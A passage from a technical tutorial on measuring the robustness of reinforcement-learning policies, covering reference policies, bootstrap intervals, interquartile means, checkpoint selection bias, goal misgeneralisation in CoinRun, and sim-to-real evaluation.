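The share of the recoverable loss that another policy avoids is its shifted score minus $S$, divided by $R - S$. For the new method, this is (608 − 320) / (640 − 320), or 90%, and for the baseline with randomised physics it is 85%. Both retained 80% of their clean scores, but neither is more than 8% below the reference, so less than a fifth of the performance is left to gain.

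The same calculation applies to the recycling-robot results. Under the mildest change, the method by Zhang and colleagues closed 85% of the gap between domain randomisation and direct training: (134.45 − 53.49) / (148.30 − 53.49).

The reference policy has to match the others in algorithm, training steps, tuning and observations. If it trained too briefly, $R$ is too low and the other policies appear to have recovered more than they did. If agents trained without the change do better than the reference policy, as in some of the games Bono and colleagues tested, $R$ is below $S$ and the share has no useful meaning. Even a well-trained reference gives only a lower bound on the best attainable score. Because it needs advance access to the changed environment, it belongs in a separate row of the results, not in the ranking of methods for unforeseen changes.

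Each reference policy covers one severity, so a sweep over six torso masses would need six. A tester with limited computing time might train just one, at the mass where the original policy starts to fail. A low score from that reference policy would suggest that the task itself has become very hard.

Sometimes a comparison only needs to show that success is possible. Ou and colleagues kept MuscleMimic frozen and trained a second network to correct its muscle commands on the stairs. Success rose from 0% to 100%, so the simulated body can climb them. They also changed the training objective and slowed the reference motion when the body fell behind, and they credit the improvement to the combination, not to the correcting network alone.

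The retrained agents from LIMEN could also serve as reference policies. With pushes twice as strong, they succeeded in 17.8% of episodes. Suppose a frozen Go1 policy, trained with ordinary pushes, succeeded in 15% under the stronger pushes. Its success rate would have fallen 35.3 points from the original 50.3%, but retraining with the same interface would recover only 2.8 of those points.

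## Repeating runs and reporting uncertainty

In the heavier-torso example, the new method scored 2.7% higher than the retrained baseline. That lead is weak evidence that the new method is better if training the same method again with a new random seed typically changes its score by 10%. Researchers have to repeat the right part of the experiment, in this case training, to find out how much of a difference could be due to chance.

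### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs | How to average it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The network's initial weights and the experience it learns from | Train more policies |
| Test context | The levels, floors or objects in the test | Test in more contexts |
| Episode | The starting position and chance events | Run more episodes |
| Noise draw | The particular errors added to the observations | Draw new errors for each episode |

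*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares a trained agent to one laboratory rat and a training algorithm to a subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze a thousand times shows how well that rat does, but reveals little about the subspecies. Similarly, a claim about a training algorithm requires several training runs, and a thousand episodes from one policy cannot replace them.

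Suppose the true average return varies between policies with a standard deviation of 15, and one policy's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50. With $R$ training runs and $E$ episodes per run, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{R} + \frac{50^2}{R E}}$$

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 6.9 |
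| 10 | 100 | 5.0 |

All three designs use 1,000 test episodes. In the first, the variation between episodes alone gives a standard error of 1.6, which is correct for a claim about that one policy but almost ten times too small for a claim about the method. A company that has already chosen the policy for its robots needs more episodes from it, rather than more training runs, to estimate its performance more precisely.

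The formula leaves out the choice of test contexts. If every policy plays the same 20 levels and those levels happen to be easy, all the scores are too high, and adding training runs does not correct this. Sharing levels and noise sequences still helps when comparing two policies, because part of the luck affects both and cancels out.

A fixed random seed does not always reproduce a training run. Agarwal and colleagues ran the Atari algorithm DER 100 times, repeated the runs with the same seeds, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations do not always give identical results.

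### One collapse in five runs

In this invented example, researchers train five policies with the same method and test each one with and without a change.

| Run | Clean score | Shifted score | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| 3 | 110 | 85 | 77% |
| 4 | 95 | 75 | 79% |
| 5 | 105 | 90 | 86% |
| Mean | 100 | 70 | 70% (ratio of means) |

No policy retained close to 70%. Run 2 retained 22%, and the other four together retained 330/410, or about 80%. Averaging the five percentages gives 69%, which also hides run 2's collapse.

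A "±" after the mean can show either a standard deviation or a confidence interval. The standard deviation of the shifted scores, 28.5, describes how much the policies differ, and more runs would only make that estimate more accurate. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the mean and narrows as runs are added. The usual 95% interval, based on Student's t-distribution, is 35 to 105. Its upper end is above every shifted score in the table because the method assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which these scores do not have.

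### Resampling whole runs

The *bootstrap* avoids that assumption by treating the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs the method could produce. For retained performance, it works as follows:

1. Draw five runs at random from the five, with replacement, so that some runs can appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take both scores of each drawn run, and divide the sum of the shifted scores by the sum of the clean ones.
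3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the ratios and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Five runs allow only $5^5$ = 3,125 ordered draws, so a program can go through them all. The resulting interval is 47% to 83%, and most of its width comes from run 2.

| Times run 2 appears in a draw | Share of draws | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% |
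| 1 | 41% | 70% |
| 2 | 20% | 59% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 47% or less |

Resampling must keep each run's clean and shifted scores together. Suppose the policies from two runs score 100 and 50 in clean conditions, and 80 and 40 after the shift. Both retain 80% of their clean score, so any resample of whole runs also gives 80%. Resampling the clean and shifted scores separately could combine two shifted scores of 40 with two clean scores of 100, giving a ratio of 40% that neither policy showed.

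Resampling the episodes as well is unnecessary. Each run's score already contains the error from its limited number of episodes, so the differences between runs include that error.

With so few runs, the interval is only a rough guide, because the bootstrap resamples only the observed runs and cannot include a failure that did not occur in them. Without run 2, every resampled ratio would lie between 77% and 86%. Patterson and colleagues describe a similar case in PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, where about 5% of the runs of the algorithm DQN did very badly. The probability that ten runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and in that case the estimated mean is too high and the estimated spread too small.

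In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. But a failure that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs. A researcher needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### The interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap

Few researchers can run each task 59 times, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for summary statistics that are reliable with only a handful of runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and scored each run by its average over 100 episodes. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see how much published results could vary. The median score across games, a common summary at the time, needed 50 to 100 runs per game to become reliable.

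*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the *interquartile mean* instead of the median. The researcher puts the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks into one list, removes the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Extreme scores then have little influence, and the result varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does.

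A *stratified* bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing runs separately within each task, so every task appears equally often in each draw. When results were pooled across 26 Atari games, the resulting intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but about right with ten. Ten runs on a single robot offer less assurance that the interval is wide enough, because there are no other tasks to pool.

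A robustness test that runs ten policies under 14 changes produces 140 scores but still has only ten training runs, so each draw in this procedure should take a policy together with all 14 of its scores.

### What the trimming removes

In the five-run example, trimming one score at each end leaves shifted scores of 75, 80 and 85 and clean scores of 95, 100 and 105. The interquartile means are 80 and 100, so the method appears to retain 80%. Run 2 could have scored −1,000 after the change without affecting this figure. The two means also cover different sets of policies, since run 3 counts only in the shifted mean and run 5 only in the clean one.

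Patterson and colleagues warn against using the interquartile mean just to reduce the number of runs needed. They observed rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Cliff World, for example, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. Trimming these runs from the average hides a real weakness of the algorithm. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, where some are trivial and others almost impossible, and report that its designers intended it for this purpose.

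The trimming can change a ranking even across tasks. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one version of the proposed method ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. Those runs affect the median because Agarwal and colleagues define it as the median of task averages, which include the collapsed runs, although the median is usually known for ignoring extreme scores. *SUN* nevertheless endorses the interquartile mean as a measure of typical performance.

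Robustness tests are often meant to find failures rather than measure typical performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games and uses the interquartile mean as its main measure, because a few very high scores can inflate an ordinary mean. That is a good reason to exclude the highest scores, but the interquartile mean also excludes the lowest quarter, where the agents that broke down after a modification are likely to be.

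Agarwal and colleagues also offer two measures that include failed runs. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, counting scores above the target as zero. With a target of 75, only run 2 falls short, by 55 points, so the gap is 55/5 = 11. A *performance profile* plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score. In the example, 80% of the runs scored above 50. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports the optimality gap alongside the interquartile mean, and warns that which algorithm appears best still depends on the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

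### The lower-tail mean

A more direct complement is the *lower-tail mean*, also called the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst scores, such as the worst 20%. In the example, the worst 20% is run 2 alone, so the lower-tail mean of the shifted scores is 20. The worst 40% is runs 2 and 4, whose mean is 47.5. Checking the clean scores of the same runs shows whether they were already weak before the change. Run 2 had the lowest clean score, but it was still 90, so the collapse would have been hard to predict from that score.

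This mean is much less precise than the overall mean because it uses few runs. The collapse rate is also very uncertain, since the standard exact 95% interval for one collapse in five runs is 0.5% to 72%. With so few runs, it is better to list all five pairs of scores than to summarize them.

A report also has to specify whether the tail consists of runs or episodes. A bad run produces a poor policy, which a team can find in testing and discard, whereas bad episodes mean that a policy sometimes fails in use. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) addresses bad episodes by penalising algorithms whose policies give widely varying returns under noise. With noisy actions on the four-legged robot Ant, SAC scored 7,360 without the penalty, against 4,386 for an evolution strategy, but came last of four algorithms with a heavy penalty. These figures are interquartile means over ten seeds, so they leave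 out the worst training runs.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Picking the *checkpoint* (saved version of a policy) with the highest clean score inflates that score and lowers the measured retention. Picking hyperparameters by their test score inflates the test score in the same way.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true clean score of 100 and a true shifted score of 70, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten clean scores will average about 107.7. That checkpoint's shifted score comes from new episodes and still averages 70, so the policy appears to retain 65% of its clean score instead of 70%. With 100 checkpoints, the figure falls to 62%.

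Choosing by the shifted score has the opposite effect. The best of ten shifted scores averages 77.7, which is 78% of a clean score of 100. The remedy in both cases is again to use separate episodes for choosing the checkpoint. If the chosen checkpoint really is better than the others, it will still score higher on the new episodes.

### What "143.9 ± 201.6" covers

Park and colleagues tested VIGOR on tasks that included opening a door with a simulated robot arm. On that task, they report a mean return of 143.9 ± 201.6, against 92.5 ± 90.9 for SRM, the next best method. The means cover all types of visual distraction and levels of difficulty, with ten random seeds. The "±" is a standard deviation, but the caption does not specify whether it was calculated from ten policy averages or from every individual result.

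Two calculations help to settle this. The first uses the overall row, which gives 131.8 ± 176.1 for four robot-arm tasks. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation for task $i$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean, pooling the results of all four tasks gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2\right) - \mu^2} = 176.2$$

This matches the published figure apart from rounding. The overall spread therefore includes differences between tasks, whose means range from 15.5 to 332.6, so it does not measure how much training runs differ.

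The second calculation uses the published 95% bootstrap interval for the overall mean, 124.9 to 138.8, which implies a standard error of about 3.5. Given the spread within each task, a stratified bootstrap would need about 1,200 independent results to produce an interval this narrow. Multiplying four tasks by ten policies, ten scenes and three levels of difficulty gives exactly 1,200. The door-opening figure therefore very probably covers 300 results from only ten policies.

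A spread larger than the mean suggests that many results were close to zero and some were very high. For example, returns of 426 in about a third of the tests and 0 in the rest would give 143.9 ± 201.6. This could happen if a third of the policies always opened the door, which would point to unreliable training, or if every policy opened it in a third of the scenes, which would point to sensitivity to particular scenes.

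VIGOR's lead of 51.4 points over SRM is hard to judge without knowing how much of the variation in results is between policies. If all 300 results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 13, and the lead would be convincing. If all the variation were between policies, the standard error would be about 70, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Publishing the ten policy averages for each method would show which case is closer to the truth.

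Park and colleagues read too much into such spreads. A variant of VIGOR that applied strong image changes to every training image scored 423.8 ± 421.9 on two simpler control tasks, and they conclude that its learning was highly unstable and depended on the seed. They may be right, but the spread also reflects differences between tasks and between distractions. By their reasoning, VIGOR's result on door opening would also count as unstable.

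The interquartile mean here removes successes as well as failures. Over the four arm tasks, VIGOR leads SRM by 43.6% in the ordinary mean but only 16.2% in the interquartile mean, and the intervals around the two interquartile means overlap. Much of VIGOR's advantage therefore seems to come from its highest returns, probably in door opening and peg insertion.

### Performance over time

All the summaries so far ignore the order of the episodes. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, argue that this order matters when conditions get worse over time. They imagine three agents that an average cannot distinguish because each has an average return of 10, even though one is steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and ends lowest.

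When the tester controls the change, Fujimoto and colleagues propose running a trained agent for a number of episodes, introducing the change halfway, and comparing it with a control run that has the same seeds but no change. The effect is the *difference in differences*, the agent's change in score minus the control's. If the agent falls from 20 to 5 while the control falls from 20 to 18, the effect is −15 − (−2) = −13. In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, both runs are identical before the change, so the tester can subtract the control's later score from the agent's, which gives 5 − 18 = −13. Fujimoto and colleagues plot the raw scores, the difference at each episode and the running total of the differences.

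They tried this on Atari games, with an adversary that altered the images from the 50th of 100 games onwards. The A2C agents generally lost no more points than the PPO agents, and much less in some games, so they conclude that A2C was more robust to constant attacks. But their protocol ranks agents by total points lost, and PPO had more points to lose because it scored higher without attacks in every Atari game in the agents' published benchmark.

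The agents were ready-made policies from a public collection, so the ten seeds appear to vary the test games and not the training. This limits the conclusion to those policies. Fujimoto and colleagues mostly word it that way, referring to the collection's A2C and PPO agents.

When the tester cannot control the change, one proposal is to fit a trend to the observed scores and forecast the next 100 episodes, with a range that should contain 99% of future values. One agent counts as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the ranges do not overlap. In tests with attacks at random times, PPO's forecasts were generally higher than A2C's, but the ranges overlapped in every game except Pong.

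The forecast assumes that a trend gradually levels off. If $\ell$ is the current level, $b$ the current slope and $\phi$ a damping factor below 1, the forecast for $h$ episodes ahead is

$$\ell + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b$$

With a level of 10, a slope of −0.1 per episode and a damping factor of $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast never falls below 9.1. If motor wear kept lowering the score by 0.1 per episode, the score would reach 0 after 100 episodes. A tester who expects steady deterioration should therefore use a different model or measure the policy at the severity expected later. If a frozen policy keeps no memory between episodes and faces a constant change, the order of the episodes carries no information, so there is no trend to forecast.

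## What a good score says about robustness

More training runs make a score more precise, but a precise score can still be poor evidence of robustness. Suppose a robot's policy keeps 95% of its return when a tester adds noise to its simulated sensors. Anyone who concludes that the policy is robust makes three assumptions, each of which can be false even if the 95% is correct: that the return still measures the intended task, that the simulated noise resembles the errors of real sensors, and that a policy which copes with noise will also cope with other changes.

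### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

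During training, "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the end wall" all earned the same reward. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

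A fall in return alone would not have shown any of this. The table gives invented results for two agents on levels where the coin has been moved.

| | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Agent B | 55% | 43% | 2% |

With a reward of 10 for the coin, both agents have a mean return of 5.5. Agent A has lost skill and may need more practice with obstacles, while Agent B still has the skill and needs training levels with the coin in other places. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths on levels like those in training and missed coins on levels with a moved coin. A tester who wants to know whether the change itself reduces skill should count both on the changed levels.

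They also turned the distinction into a calculation for a small grid world. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. When an agent walked to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was heading for a goal. When an agent got stuck after its starting point had moved, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, where counting outcomes is the practical alternative.

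#### How many coins were luck

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent gained only 3.63 of the 44.5 points between that program and a perfect score, or 8%, so its score is weak evidence of robustness. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that even this gain came from avoiding monsters and pits. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

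Their paper promotes a proprietary method, which raised the rate to 71.70%. The agent trained with this method had explored levels with moved coins, received one piece of human feedback about which goal was correct and then trained further, so its score is not comparable with those of frozen policies.

### When the return doesn't change

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can also keep its full return. If the coin stays at the end of the level, an agent that ignores coins can score just as well on new levels, with noisy images and with different artwork. These results would be correct, but they wouldn't show that the agent had learned to collect coins.

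*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the levels that can reveal the problem. It calls the unintended goal a *proxy goal*. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does clearly worse than the best possible on the true goal. On every other level, pursuing the true goal instead of the proxy earns little or no extra reward. A few distinguishing levels in a large test barely change the average score. If 2% of the levels in a CoinRun test had a moved coin, the program that only moves right would average just 0.9 points (0.02 × 44.5) less than if it played those levels perfectly.

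The same arithmetic applies to training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that is best for the proxy goal gets the best possible return on all other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If $\alpha$ is 0.5% and training stops within 1% of the best possible return, the training score cannot rule out such a policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this and look for the threshold in three small maze games.

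| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Go right | 2%, the smallest share above zero that they tried |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents in the maze games did well on ordinary levels but badly on distinguishing levels, where they still scored highly on the proxy goal. Measuring the return for a suspected proxy goal alongside the true one is easy to add to any test, but the tester has to suspect the right proxy.

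It is hard to guess how much variety is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level made agents cope with coins anywhere. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

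A tester can look for distinguishing levels without knowing the proxy goal by searching for high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return. Worst-case tests usually search for low return instead, which can lead them to levels that no policy could solve, where regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on high-regret levels, and the strongest version of their method learned the true goal even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing. But that version was given the best possible return for every level. When the method instead estimated that return from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

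Other recent work tries to predict the learned goal or to identify it by inspecting the policy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from over 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, and proposes a model that uses an agent's training to predict its behaviour in such environments. Few policies are small enough to inspect directly, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one in the form of a small decision tree. The tree showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved.

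### Policies that do not use their observations

A policy that ignores its sensors, as DrQ's may have done in CARLA, retains 100% of its performance in every observation test, including the worst-case ones. A tester can check for this by replacing the policy's observations with ones recorded in a different episode. If the return stays the same, the policy's score under noise is no evidence about its perception.

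Such independence can be useful. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies that receive only their own recent actions and rewards. If a car gets more reward near the centre of the track, a falling reward indicates that it should steer differently, and its recent actions and rewards help determine the direction. Because the policy doesn't use images, it also works when the graphics change. Byrd and colleagues moved one policy from a 2D racing game to a 3D version of the same track without retraining it.

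They also swapped the colours in three environments and ran 50 trials with each version.

| Task | Mean reward, original colours | Mean reward, swapped colours | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a target | 97.06 | 95.96 | 98.9% |
| Balancing a pole | 758.74 | 755.45 | 99.6% |
| Car racing | 775.37 | 715.93 | 92.3% |

The colours cannot have affected these policies, because the policies receive no images. The table therefore shows how much a percentage can change when the colours have no effect. The car's apparent loss of 7.7% is only 1.2 standard errors, if the trials were independent. The difference for the moving point is small but is about 2.8 standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. Something else, such as the starting positions, may therefore have differed between the two sets of trials.

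Policies of this kind score lower from the start than a policy that knows the full state. They reached 95% of its score on the moving point, 66% on the pole and 70% on the car. When the point moved in six dimensions instead of one, the share of the best possible reward fell from 98.7% to 57.2%, because a single number gives little information about a position in six dimensions. The method also needs a reward that changes at almost every step, and the controls and dynamics have to stay the same. Byrd and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

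The policy also needs a reward signal when it is in use. In one pole-balancing experiment, a network estimated the reward from camera images, and the policy's score fell from 836 to 736. When a policy that needed the full state used estimates from the same number of images, its score fell from 915 to 189, no better than random actions. However, estimating the reward from images makes the policy depend again on what the camera shows.

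### False reports that raised success

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) describes an agent that did better when its observations were wrong. The agent, a language model, had to solve the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that block one another in a pattern it had to discover. On each move, it chose a part to move and then learned the result. It had 20 moves to free the last part.

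In ten trials per condition with a real robot arm, OpenAI's o1 eventually solved the puzzle 80% of the time, whether it received colour images, images with depth or an exact description of the parts. But it needed 11 moves to reach that rate with colour images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread about 22% of the results from the images and only 5% from the description.

Zenkri and Brock then simulated the puzzle with another model, GPT-4o, and reversed the reported result of each move with a fixed probability. With accurate reports, the model succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%). Success peaked at about 20 of 30 trials, or about 2.85 times that rate, when 40% of the reports were false, and declined at higher levels. The increase is unlikely to be chance, but 30 trials per level are too few to place the peak at exactly 40%.

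They suggest that false reports interrupted a bad habit. With accurate reports, the model repeated a sequence of moves in roughly 80% of trials, and at the peak this figure was about a quarter lower. When a part doesn't move, an accurate report gives the model no new information, and it tends to make the same choices again. The evidence for this is a correlation of −0.69 between repetition and success. Part of that correlation may arise because failed trials run for all 20 moves, which leaves more time for a repetition.

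Zenkri and Brock warn that success rates alone can mislead, and they do not conclude that noise improved the model's reasoning. They say the simulation supports a plausible mechanism but does not directly explain the results on the real robot, where a different model chose the moves. They add that both models come from one company and are no longer state of the art, so newer ones may behave differently.

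The retained score of 285% here mostly reflects a poor clean score rather than extraordinary robustness. Something similar may have happened in *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023), where a policy that pushes objects seemed to do slightly better with some independent noise than with none. When noise improves the score, the tester should look at what the policy does without it.

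### From the simulator to the real robot

Even if the return measures the right task, the simulated change may not resemble the one the robot will encounter. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) checked this with a three-jointed robot finger that has to reach or push a cube. An *encoder*, a network trained in advance on simulated pictures, reduced each camera image to ten numbers, and the policy took those numbers and the joint readings as input. The researchers trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies.

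The policies were trained on cubes of four colours and tested on other colours, which either only the encoder had seen or were new to the encoder as well. Policies with a higher training reward tended to do better on colours the encoder had seen, but training reward did not predict the results on colours that were new to the encoder.

For the reaching task, Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of the policies on the real robot without further training. Policies that had done well with entirely new colours in the simulator tended to do well there too. The real robot's red cube was not new to the policies, but the camera images were unlike anything the encoder had trained on. The harder simulated test apparently predicted real performance because it also gave the encoder unfamiliar images. The 960 policies shared 96 encoders, so they are not 960 independent cases. For pushing, the evidence from the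 real robot consists of selected policies and example episodes.

Newer studies, mostly of policies that learned from demonstrations, also report close agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates across three tasks, four kinds of policy and several levels of difficulty. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.911. The simulator in *RoboWorld* (2026) is a neural network that predicts the next camera image. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched a public ranking from real robots, and the match improved with more trials across more varied scenes and tasks.

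Simulated success rates can correlate closely with real ones and still give the wrong percentage for how much of its success rate a policy retains after a change. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated episodes before the change and 72% after it, so that it retains 80% of its success rate. If the real robot's success rate is always 30 points lower, it falls from 60% to 42%, and the policy retains 70%, even though the simulated and real rates correlate perfectly. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found a similar pattern in some tasks, where the simulator matched the trend in real success rates but not their level.

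When choosing between policies, their order matters more than their exact success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing rankings, and describes a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of real episodes and in 70%, 75% and 50% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the first two, which differ by 0.10 in reality, so the measure is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067. *SimFoundry* reports a value of 0.018 for this measure.

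These results do not yet show that simulated robustness tests predict robustness in use. A simulator can rank eight policies correctly because some are better than others, without correctly predicting how much performance any of them loses. *WorldComposer* comes closer to showing this, since its comparison includes several levels of difficulty and the trends across them agree. By contrast, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) drew its 20 starting positions per task from the simulator's training data, where a learned simulator should be most accurate.

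*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that the match between paired real and simulated trials can depend on the task, the policy and the kind of variation, and may be weak. To address this, it averages 20 simulated trials for each real starting position, each begun from a point in a 2 cm square around that position. A simulator that has proved accurate for new lighting still needs to be checked separately against some real trials before anyone relies on it for changes in friction.

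A good score in a simulator is weaker evidence of robustness if the policy was tuned against that simulator. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even minor differences between the simulator and reality can make it hard to turn gains in a simulated score into gains on the robot.

### From one change to another

The relative ranking of PIE-G and SGQN reversed between colour changes and camera changes. Wibowo and colleagues conclude from such results that strong performance under one shift doesn't establish robustness under others.

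Papers on individual methods also show that a method can handle one kind of change better than another. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) tested the same policies on six walking and running tasks. Its method had the best overall results with changed body masses and noisy actions, but with noisy observations it led only while the noise was small. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested a method that learns from recordings. When an adversary altered the robot's next state, this method lost 37.9% of its performance, while the two baselines lost 73.6% and 84.0%. It was less successful with altered robot bodies, which the paper attributes to the recordings not including such bodies.

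An agent protected against deliberate errors may still be vulnerable to ordinary ones. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) cites work by Korkmaz in which policies trained against an adversary could still be sensitive to disturbances designed without reference to the policy. Training with noise may not help an agent handle noise, either. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cart-pole experiments from 2022 in which agents trained with noisy observations did worse than agents trained without them at every level of test noise.

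Measuring how strongly one kind of robustness goes with another requires testing many policies, each under several changes, rather than comparing a few methods. Träuble and colleagues tested enough policies to do this and found a moderate correlation between results on their two colour tests. But both tests changed the appearance of the same cube, so they provide no evidence about robustness to sensor offsets or changes in friction.

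*ARCUS-H*, a forum post about a set of stress tests, covers a wider range, with 51 policy configurations and eight kinds of stress. It reports a correlation of only 0.24 between clean return and stability under stress. The post is unreviewed, and its figures are inconsistent. The headline gives the share of variation in stability explained by return as 3.7%, but the reported R-squared is 0.057, or 5.7%. The correlation also doesn't measure how results under one kind of stress relate to results under another.

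A larger study would have to deal with the fact that good policies tend to score well in every test. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between scores under changes A and B, and let $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ be their correlations with the clean score C. The partial correlation removes the part that a linear effect of the clean score can explain:

$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

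If $r_{AB}$ is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.7, the result is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.22. General skill would then account for most of the apparent link between the two kinds of robustness.

Träuble and colleagues made a similar correction when they asked whether encoders that separate colour, position and joint angles more cleanly lead to better generalisation. They found a weak correlation, but it disappeared once they controlled for how accurately a small network could recover those quantities from the encoder's output.

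Correlating two retained percentages instead of two scores does not avoid the problem, because both percentages have the same clean score as their denominator. An error in that score moves both in the same direction, so they can appear related even if the policy's responses to the two changes are unrelated.
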